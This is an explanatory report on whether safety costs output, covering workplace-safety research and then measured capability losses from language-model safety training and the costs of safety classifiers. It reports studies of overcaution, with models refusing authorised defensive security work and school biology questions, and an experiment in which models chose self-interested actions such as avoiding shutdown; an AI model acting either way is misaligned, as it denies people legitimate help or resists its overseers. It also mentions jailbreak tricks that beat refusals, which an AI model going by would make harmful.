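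Pressure to produce can also cause injuries among people who are trying to follow the rules. For *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate* (2023), Lee, Tomas and colleagues surveyed 176 American workers twice, a month apart. Those under more production pressure reported more lapses of memory and attention, and those with more lapses reported more injuries. The link between pressure and lapses was stronger where workers feared losing valued features of their jobs. Lee and colleagues argue that attention is limited, and that keeping up output uses attention workers need to avoid mistakes. If so, safety and output partly conflict even where everyone wants to work safely. But the researchers measured pressure and lapses in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first, and their online sample may not resemble factory workers.

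### What managers expect their superiors to reward

Managers have to guess what the people above them want, just as workers do. In an experiment reported in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisory Layoff Decisions*, Probst and Brubaker (2007) asked 57 people to act as supervisors and recommend layoffs among four subordinates who differed in how safe and how productive they were. The researchers also varied whether the company emphasised safety or production.

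The company's stated priority influenced the participants' own recommendations. But whatever that priority was, they expected upper management to lay off safe workers more than productive ones.

This was a small laboratory study with nobody's job at stake, and it measured people's expectations of upper management rather than upper management's actual behavior. Still, a supervisor who expects superiors to value output above all has a reason to protect output, even after hearing that safety comes first. The crew will then judge which matters more from what the supervisor does.

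Caskey and Ozel looked for evidence of pressure at the top of companies. Stock analysts forecast each listed company's profits, and investors can react sharply if the company falls short. eBay's share price dropped 22% when its fourth-quarter 2004 earnings were one cent per share below the forecast, according to the two researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Companies that only just meet a forecast are more likely than others to have strained to do so, for example by cutting spending late in the year.

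Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies that met earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share with rates at companies that missed forecasts or beat them by more. They used more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 firms, covering 2002 to 2011. The median rate was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in the first group and 3.69 in the second, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the first group's rate was roughly 12% higher.

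Injuries were higher at firms under pressure to meet forecasts when output per employee rose and when discretionary spending fell by an unusual amount. This is consistent with managers pushing employees harder and cutting training or supervision. But companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used a much broader category of spending instead. The study was also observational, so the pressure may not have caused the injuries. A company with weak management might both struggle to meet forecasts and have more injuries.

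The researchers have described managers' thinking in two different ways. In their summary, managers underestimate the cost of injuries and lose sight of safety because that cost is indirect and arrives late, while the earnings target is close and obvious. But in EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?*, Ozel said that managers face an economic trade-off and "sometimes they might decide to risk injuries", in which case they may know the cost and accept it.

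The data fit both accounts. The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and at firms with a lot of government business, which a poor safety record can jeopardise. Caskey and Ozel suggested that these conditions make the cost of injuries harder to overlook. But they also make injuries more expensive, so a manager who calculated the costs correctly would take more care too. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to ask managers, before the results came in, what they expected injuries to cost.

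The Review also describes 2020 research that found worker safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms took listed companies private. This agrees with Gilje and Wittry's finding that coal mines were less safe under listed owners. One explanation is that the companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts. Another is that private-equity owners want a clean safety record to show buyers when they sell.

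### Why prevented problems earn no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, a 2001 article by MIT management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, offers an account of how competent managers come to undervalue prevention. The article is mainly about why companies' efforts to improve quality and efficiency fail, but the same reasoning applies to safety work.

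A factory's output depends on how many hours people spend producing and how much they produce in each hour. Maintenance, training and fixing faulty routines keep hourly output high, but they take hours away from production. When output falls short of a target, a manager can either press people to produce more or have them spend time improving the process. Pressing them works at once, while improving the process takes months and makes the shortfall worse in the meantime.

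A hypothetical factory shows how people can be misled into seeing safety and output as opposed. Its staff work 100 hours a week, spend 10 of them on prevention, and make 10 units in each of the other 90, or 900 units a week. A new manager cancels the prevention work, and output immediately rises to 1,000 units a week, but without maintenance, output per hour then falls by 2% a month.

| Time since the cut | Units per week |
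|---|---|
| Before the cut | 900 |
| Immediately after | 1,000 |
| 5 months | 904 |
| 6 months | 886 |
| 12 months | 785 |

For five months, the output figures make cancelling prevention look like a good decision. Output doesn't drop below its old level until half a year has passed, and by then there are plenty of other things to blame. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers tend to blame the workers. Because output rose when they applied pressure, managers conclude that workers had been slacking, and they apply more pressure when output falls. Workers then cut more corners to keep up, which makes the process even worse.

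Reversing the decision is also painful. If the manager restores the 10 hours of prevention after a year, weekly output will at first drop by a tenth, from 785 units to about 706, and the manager will correctly attribute the drop to prevention. The benefit will come later and be hard to notice, because it consists largely of breakdowns that don't happen. A worker who replaces a worn part in time has nothing to show for the effort, unlike a colleague who gets a broken machine running overnight.

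Repenning and Sterman used case studies and simulation models, which can show that the process is possible and has happened, but not how often it explains a manager's view of safety. Their mechanism also applies only if prevention later raises output by at least as much as it first reduces it. An AI safeguard that protects only people outside the company may never do that, in which case a manager is right to see it as a net loss for the company.

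### How organisations drift towards danger

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish accident researcher, described a slower process in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if they cross one, the workload becomes unbearable if they cross another, and the work is no longer safe if they cross the third.

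Managers ask for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures are constant, and together they move the work towards the limit of safe operation. Safety rules and campaigns counter these pressures, but usually less steadily.

People notice when money runs short or when they are exhausted, but they can't easily tell how close they are to an accident, especially in a well-protected system. If a plant has three layers of protection and someone disables one to save time, nothing happens, because the other two still work. People see the time saved without seeing that the safety margin has shrunk. The new way of working becomes normal, and the next shortcut is added to it. Eventually a kind of slip that people have made many times without harm causes a disaster.

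Several people can contribute to the drift without knowing about one another. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made the decisions about the ship's design, timetable, loading and crew work. Each could have had a sensible reason for a decision without seeing how it combined with the others.

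In Rasmussen's model, safety and efficiency really do conflict, since each shortcut saves something. But safety also comes to seem more expensive as people drift from the written procedure. Once a timetable depends on the shortcut, going back to the procedure means cancelling sailings or hiring staff, so it seems far more expensive than when everyone followed it. A weakness of the model is that its support comes from studies of accidents. Researchers who start from a disaster will nearly always find earlier compromises, but they rarely check how many organisations made similar compromises and stayed safe, or tightened their practices in time.

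### Real, exaggerated or self-inflicted

A company that wants to change its employees' view that safety and output conflict needs to know where that view comes from. If the conflict is real, reassuring people won't help, and the company has to find a safety measure that reduces output less or accept the lost output. If employees exaggerate the conflict, better information could correct their view. If the belief helps cause the conflict, the company may have to change its targets and routines before the evidence changes.

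| Source | Does the belief reflect a real conflict? | Does it exaggerate one? | Does it help create one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar and Luria | Untested for output; workers judge rewards | Untested | Some support: low ratings go with unsafe behaviour |
| Zohar and Polachek | Output not measured | Output not measured | Good evidence that changing the message changes safety |
| Morrow and colleagues | Consistent with it | Can't tell | Consistent with it, but direction unknown |
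| Kath and colleagues | No evidence | Suggests why errors go uncorrected | Little evidence |
| Probst and Brubaker | No evidence | Predictions not checked against real decisions | Suggests how it could start |
| Caskey and Ozel | Some support: output per worker and injuries rise together | Possible, if managers overlook injury costs | No evidence |
| Lee and colleagues | Some support: pressure goes with lapses | Untested | Untested |
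| Repenning and Sterman | Yes, in the short run | Yes, over a longer period | Yes, through neglected prevention |
| Rasmussen | Yes, shortcuts save effort and money | Not directly | Yes, as plans come to depend on shortcuts |

The entries for Repenning and Sterman and for Rasmussen describe what their models imply, and carry less weight than a measurement would.

The evidence for a real conflict between safety and output is stronger than it appears in the table, because the best of it comes from measured output. Coal mines that became safer after a nearby disaster also produced less per hour, so a miner there who thought that safety slowed the work would have been correct.

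Exaggeration is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. A researcher would need to know both what people believe a safety measure costs and what it actually costs at the same workplace, and none of these studies has both. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting Workplace Safety Right* comes closest. It calls the trade-off between safety and productivity false, and reports that in most of the workplaces studied, people felt they had to break rules to get the work done. Some of the plants had exemplary records on both safety and productivity.

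However, those findings don't show that the workers were wrong. Where a quota leaves no time for the safety rule, workers can't follow the rule and meet the quota, even if workers at a better-run plant could do both. But their managers would be wrong to conclude from this that safety always lowers output.

People don't have to see safety and output as opposites. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* treats pressure to produce and safety climate as separate perceptions, because a company can give high priority to both, or to only one. A questionnaire on which workers must choose between safety and output will miss the companies that insist on both.

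The evidence that believing in the conflict helps create it comes from separate sources. A supervisor who expects superiors to reward output talks mostly about speed. The crew infers that shortcuts are welcome and takes them. Management then sets the next target from the output that the shortcuts made possible, and a crew that follows the rules can no longer reach it. Probst and Brubaker's participants had the expectation that starts this sequence, and Zohar and Polachek showed that supervisors' messages affect safety. The last step is an inference from Rasmussen's model, and none of these researchers followed the whole sequence in one company. Something similar could happen at an AI lab if managers assume that safeguards delay launches and so put off the safeguard work until a model is nearly ready, when it probably will delay the launch.

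## How much capability does safety training remove?

Managers at an AI lab may believe safety training makes a model less capable. This is easier to check than the effect of a safety rule on a factory's output, because researchers can copy a model, train the copy to be safer and give both versions the same test. Published results range from a loss of 39 percentage points to a gain of two or three. Much of that spread comes from how researchers trained and tested the models.

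### Defining and measuring the loss

Researchers usually measure the safety tax on harmless reasoning tasks, such as maths, science and coding problems:

change in performance = score after safety training − score before

If a model scores 60% before safety training and 55% after, the change is −5 points and the safety tax is 5 points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises. This is reasonable for a single result but misleading in an average. Suppose safety training has no effect, and chance makes half of all tests come out 2 points lower and half 2 points higher. The average change is zero, but the average tax is 1 point because gains count as zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes there is a loss before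 anyone measures it.

Most researchers start with an open model, one that anyone can download. They test it, fine-tune it (train it further on a fairly small set of examples) and test it again.

The measured loss of capability depends on the test. Safety training can damage a model's coding but not its maths, and averaging the scores will hide this. Some tests also have very few questions. AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, has 30, so each wrong answer lowers the score by 3.3 percentage points.

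Refusals can also look like lost ability. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems, but after safety training it declines 10 of those 80 because something in them sounds dangerous. Its score falls to 70, although it could still solve all 80. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company runs some biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse, because refusals would otherwise lower the scores. Independent testers had a related problem with Fable 5, which hands some requests to an older model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, only one of which included the older model's answers.

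How much capability a model loses in safety training probably depends most on the training recipe. A crude recipe can cause losses that a careful one avoids. Extra maths or coding practice in the recipe can also hide a loss. To isolate the effect of the safety examples, researchers would have to compare the model with one that had the same practice but no safety training.

### Early findings

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study the "alignment tax", in 2021. They looked at whether models trained to behave well became weaker than models without that training.

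In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model on people's judgements of its answers lowered its scores on some standard language tests. They reduced the loss by mixing in text from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered the scores of small models but raised those of large ones. A later study by Lin and colleagues, which the 2025 survey describes, found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights (the numbers a model learns) of different versions of a model.

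This work established that the loss of capability depends on the training method and perhaps on the size of the model. But the researchers trained their models to be helpful as well as harmless, so their figures don't isolate the effect of safety training.

### Large losses in reasoning models

Interest in the question revived in 2025 with the spread of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 dangerous questions and safe responses. In the first, DirectRefusal, every response was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, taken from the SafeChain collection, had responses with long chains of reasoning.

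Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of dangerous questions. Training with SafeChain cut harmful answers to 30.8% and lowered the reasoning average to 56.3%. Training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8% but lowered the reasoning average to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary model that s1.1-32B was built from.

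The tradeoff between safety and reasoning is less consistent than these results suggest. Nearly half of the 7-point loss from SafeChain comes from AIME24, where the model got three more questions wrong. Huang and colleagues also tried SafeChain on two other models, using GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A DeepSeek model lost one point, or two questions out of 198, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

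The training method was also crude. Neither dataset contained harmless questions with normal answers, so the model was trained only on handling dangerous requests, over five passes through the data. The DirectRefusal run took about ten minutes and also taught the model to think briefly before responding, which could easily carry over to maths problems that need long reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also found that reasoning training made the model less safe. The ordinary model had given harmful answers to 16.7% of dangerous questions, and reasoning training more than tripled that rate. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a smaller effect without retraining. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, lets users switch reasoning on and off. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers by between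 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points at all four sizes tested, although the increase for the largest model could have been chance.

Later training can also undo earlier safety training. In OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage, Latif and colleagues found that unsafe answers on one test rose from 4.8% after the first round of fine-tuning to 9.8% in the final version. A lab that keeps improving a model may therefore have to repeat its safety training and risk losing capability each time.

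### A before-and-after table

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the loss depended on who had written the training examples. Safety examples usually come from people or another AI model, whose style and way of reasoning differ from those of the model being trained. Fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing each example word by word, so it learns the other author's habits along with the refusals. Those habits may displace the ones it uses to solve problems.

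In the researchers' method, distribution-grounded refinement, the model being trained rewrites each example in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, the researchers keep the original example. They then fine-tune the model on the resulting dataset as usual.

The table gives their results, in percent, for s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model Huang and colleagues used. Both safety-trained versions were trained on DirectRefusal.

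| Test | Before safety training | After, with original examples | After, with rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.9 | 25.8 | 37.9 |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 81.4 | 10.2 | 65.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.0 | 26.6 | 71.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 28.7 | 11.5 | 20.1 |
| Reasoning average | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Safe responses, average of three tests | 38.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

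With the original examples, the reasoning average fell from 57.8 to 18.5, a loss of 39.3 points. With the rewritten ones, it fell to 48.7, a loss of 9.1 points. Rewriting therefore prevented about three-quarters of the loss, but the model still lost almost a sixth of its original score.

The improved version was less safe on WildJailbreak, a test made up of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. It failed on 22 of the 250 prompts, compared with 3 for the version trained on the original examples, so the share of safe responses fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. The two versions' average safety scores are close, and Xie and colleagues describe their safety as comparable.

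Some of the 39-point loss probably came from refusals rather than lost reasoning. In a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the original model answered every question, but the version trained on DirectRefusal answered about half. Xie and colleagues noticed that their trained models kept repeating stock refusal phrases, and used this to explain why the answers to maths problems differed so much from the original model's. If they are right, the model was refusing some of the maths problems.

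A different training set, R1-ACT, provides stronger evidence. After ordinary fine-tuning on it, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions offer ten choices and guessing would score about 10%. Poor reasoning alone could hardly produce a score that low, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer, either because it refused or because it was still writing when it reached the researchers' 5,000-token limit. The limit may also have lowered the starting score. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of a comparable model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

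The same recipe can also produce very different figures. Both teams fine-tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and Tiansheng Huang worked on both papers. Huang and colleagues reported a drop of 42.8 points on MATH500, while Xie and colleagues reported 18.2. Differences in testing or chance variation between training runs must explain most of the gap.

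The explanation that unfamiliar text causes the damage has better support than any single figure. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600, the model's maths answers drifted further from its old style, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they held the number at 600 and raised the rewritten share from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both results fit the explanation, although rewriting may also have softened the examples in ways that make a model refuse less.

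### Methods that shrink the loss

A model may need very little safety data. Xie and colleagues found that just 10 examples from DirectRefusal raised the average share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the full 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. They concluded that the model could already recognise dangerous requests and needed only a little training to act on that. If so, most of the examples in a typical academic experiment add little safety while continuing to weaken reasoning. However, after training on 10 examples, the model still refused about half of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous. In a case study of one small model, Latif and colleagues used just 30 distinct prompts to make it safer and largely kept its accuracy in maths.

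In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a copy of itself that had instructions to be safe, to see which parts of an answer safety training needs to change. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of a response, where the model starts either to help or to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so most of its effect falls on text that has little to do with that choice.

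In OPSA, the model being trained writes its own response to a request. At each token, a copy of the model with safety instructions computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training moves the model towards those probabilities. Where the two models' probabilities are already close, as they are through most of a response, training changes almost nothing.

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with fine-tuning on SafeChain, whose examples come from another model, and with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on safe responses it generated earlier. The data for all three methods included harmless requests, unlike the datasets Huang and colleagues used. The table shows the change in average score on five maths, science and coding tests.

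| Model | Average before (%) | SafeChain (points) | ThinkSafe (points) | OPSA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | −12.7 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | −5.1 | −3.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | −3.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 |

Across the five models, capability scores fell by an average of 4.5 points with SafeChain, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. OPSA also made the models safest, cutting the average rate of harmful responses from 54% to 12%, while SafeChain only reduced it to 41%. Larger safety gains therefore don't always come with larger capability losses.

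The loss was smaller in larger Qwen3 models (the number in each name is the size in billions of parameters), which agrees with what Bai and colleagues found in 2022. But the R1-Distill models don't follow this pattern with every method. The 2.5-point gain for Qwen3-8B came entirely from coding. Its maths and science scores fell slightly, and its refusal rate on one set of harmless requests rose from 0.5% to 11%.

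Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the loss mathematically. At each training step, their method calculates how the model's weights should change to improve safety, s, and how they should change to improve reasoning, r. If the two pull in opposite directions, meaning that s · r is negative, it removes the part of the safety change that opposes reasoning:

s′ = s − (s · r / |r|²) r

In an imaginary model with only two weights, suppose the best change for safety is s = (3, −2) and the best change for reasoning is r = (0, 1). They conflict over the second weight, since s · r = −2. The formula gives s′ = (3, 0), which keeps the part of the safety change that doesn't harm reasoning and drops the rest. The guarantee that reasoning is unharmed is exact only for infinitely small steps, and real training takes many larger ones. It also covers only the kinds of reasoning task in the training mix.

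Sun and colleagues' approach barely changed average scores, which went from 45.9% to 47.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% in one with 7 billion, and from 73.4% to 73.8% in one with 14 billion. Five other methods they applied to the largest model lowered its average by 0.8 to 9 points. They write that their approach effectively eliminates the safety tax, but some losses don't show up in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%.

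The method also gives the model maths and coding practice during safety training, so a comparison with the model before training includes any gains from that practice. Sun and colleagues use a stricter comparison in their mathematical analysis, with a model that has had only the reasoning practice, but their headline results compare against the model before training. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) has a similar problem with its comparison. It reports higher scores on four reasoning tests after adding one component to its safety training, but both models compared were safety-trained.

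A lab could also start safety training much earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without AI-written documents that described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the text. The models then chose between two actions, one of which served the AI's own interests, for example by avoiding shutdown. They chose the self-interested action 45% of the time without the extra documents and 9% with them, and a large difference remained after identical later training. This is a different kind of safety from refusing dangerous requests, so the method would add to the others rather than replace them.

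The average score on seven capability tests was 49% without the documents, 45% when the model was trained on them throughout pretraining and 47% when it was trained on them only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. One of the largest drops was on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 66% to 55%. Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, so the researchers did not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary.

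### From open models to leading labs

Leading labs have good reason to expect smaller losses than the worst academic results. Tice and colleagues based their later training on the public recipe for OLMo 3. About 7% of its example conversations (150,000 of 2.15 million) were about safety, whereas Huang and colleagues trained their models only on dangerous questions. Reasoning ability may also have been unusually fragile in the s1.1 models, which had acquired it from only about 1,000 worked examples. Another 1,000 examples of something else could plausibly undo that. The ability would probably be harder to remove from a model that a lab had spent months training to reason.

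Researchers who propose a remedy also have an incentive to start from a case where the ordinary method greatly reduces capability. Xie and colleagues could report a gain of 30 points only because that loss was so large. Labs, by contrast, have an incentive to find settings that do little damage, and they have far more computing power for the search.

Academic figures could also be too low. Labs need their models to withstand people who try many ways to get round a refusal, and the open models fall far short of that. Fu and colleagues reduced harmful responses from Qwen3-8B to 2% on standard tests, but at least one of a collection of human-written tricks still worked for 62% of the harmful tasks. Closing that gap with safety training alone might remove much more capability than the first improvement did. The capability tests also consist mostly of general maths, science and coding, so they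 would not measure damage to subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology or network security, where a model is most likely to become too cautious.

Sun and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test at a leading lab's scale when they applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The loss is small, but one knowledge test is weak evidence about harder reasoning.

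Careful safety training seems most likely to lower general benchmark scores by between zero and a few points, though this estimate is inferred from smaller models rather than measured directly. Managers who expect to lose tens of points are probably thinking of the crudest training methods. Even if the average doesn't fall, scores in individual subjects might, so managers should check those too.

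The labs could answer this question by publishing scores for the same model with and without safety training. The capabilities summary in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead compares the two products, which have identical weights, so the differences between them show the effect of classifiers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 does compare a helpful-only version with the fully trained one, but on a test of running online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version was not capable enough to run a campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused. These results don't show how well either version reasons about harmless problems.

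Since Anthropic already makes helpful-only models, it could give them ordinary maths and coding tests at little extra cost. The results would be informative but imperfect, because Anthropic makes these models by training harmlessness out of a model that already has it. That training could itself change what the model can do, and it doesn't remove harmlessness completely. In a sample of test transcripts, Anthropic found six in which the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing before going ahead, and two in which it held back from part of a dangerous biology task.

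## What do safeguards cost users and operators after release?

Unlike safety training, a classifier leaves the model's own abilities intact. Its costs arise each time someone uses the product, and they fall on users, the lab and operators, the businesses that build their own products on a lab's model. Labs can measure several of these costs quite precisely, but not the harm that a classifier prevents.

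### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request or answer on how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. If the lab lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests.

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten in every million requests are harmful and a lab is choosing among three classifier thresholds.

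| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 10 | 100 (0.01%) | 5.7% |
| Medium | 9 of 10 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.9% |
| Low | 10 of 10 | 10,000 (1%) | 0.1% |

At the medium threshold, the classifier catches nearly all the harmful requests and lets through 99.9% of the harmless ones, but it still makes more than a hundred wrong flags for every correct one. An employee who read through the flagged requests could easily conclude that the classifier doesn't work.

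Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches one more harmful request and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones. If each wrong block costs a user $2 in lost time, stopping that one request costs users $18,000. That cost would be absurd if the request were for a spam email. But avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of $100 billion in damage is worth $100,000, so the same threshold could be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons.

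*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic set thresholds for classifiers trained from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. An earlier prototype, which put protection first, had refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For the later classifiers, the researchers first capped false positives. One cap allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most test attacks within the caps. A team that believed users would tolerate more false positives could have set higher caps and blocked more attacks, so beliefs about what users will tolerate can affect a safeguard's strength before anyone has measured its effect on real users.

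Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should get help only with requests that are unlikely to cause harm.

A lab can also build a better classifier, which catches as much harm with fewer false positives. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Someone who had tested only Sonnet 5 might conclude that a safeguard has to turn away more than a third of legitimate work to stop four toxins in five.

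Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has improved its classifier or only moved the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but did not report how many it missed before or after the change.

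### Why a small average cost can feel large

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose the figure is exactly 5%, every session carries the same risk, and one interruption doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a person with 20 sessions a week has at least one interruption is then:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So 64% of such users would meet the safeguard in any given week. At 1% of sessions, 18% of them would.

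The risk of interruption depends heavily on what people use the model for. Suppose a tenth of users work in fields such as biology and have 41% of their sessions interrupted, while everyone else has 1% interrupted. The average is still 5%, but now only about 26% of users have an interruption in a given week. Users in the affected fields have about eight each and account for 82% of all interruptions.

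Real interruptions seem to cluster in this way. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, found that the model blocked all 15 school biology questions and none of the 45 questions on maths, philosophy and econometrics. The test was run at a single point in time and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, but so large a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

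Safeguards can also obstruct cybersecurity staff. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often refused to help with authorised defensive work when a request used the same language as an attack. The models refused 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to break into and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused more often when users said they had permission, perhaps because attackers would say the same thing. These refusals came from safety-trained models, so a lab could not remove them just by adjusting a separate classifier.

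A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but an automated system may stop. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, point out that when a model runs a multi-step protein-design job, one refusal can end the job. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a refusal that ends the job, about 40% of jobs will fail. Fallback to a weaker model reduces these failures where it works, because that model can finish the step.

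Safeguards may burden operators even if the classifier never blocks them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, to deal better with misuse. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules might find this a bigger obstacle than an occasional refusal.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost to run

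The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They cut the success rate of a set of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary, reports that the increase was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, though the classifiers may still have added refusals. If the estimate is right, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues extended the same methods to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

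*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less computing power. A probe checks every exchange by running a simple calculation on the model's internal signals as the model writes. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those signals. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some computing power but doesn't interrupt the user unless the combined score is also too high.

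Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with Anthropic's earlier design and two intermediate versions.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
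| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the earlier design. The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to an intermediate version, which used the most computing power of any in the table. Applying the 3.5% to the 2025 overhead of 23.7% gives about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller, cheaper model.

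The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final system. This comparison is also rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models.

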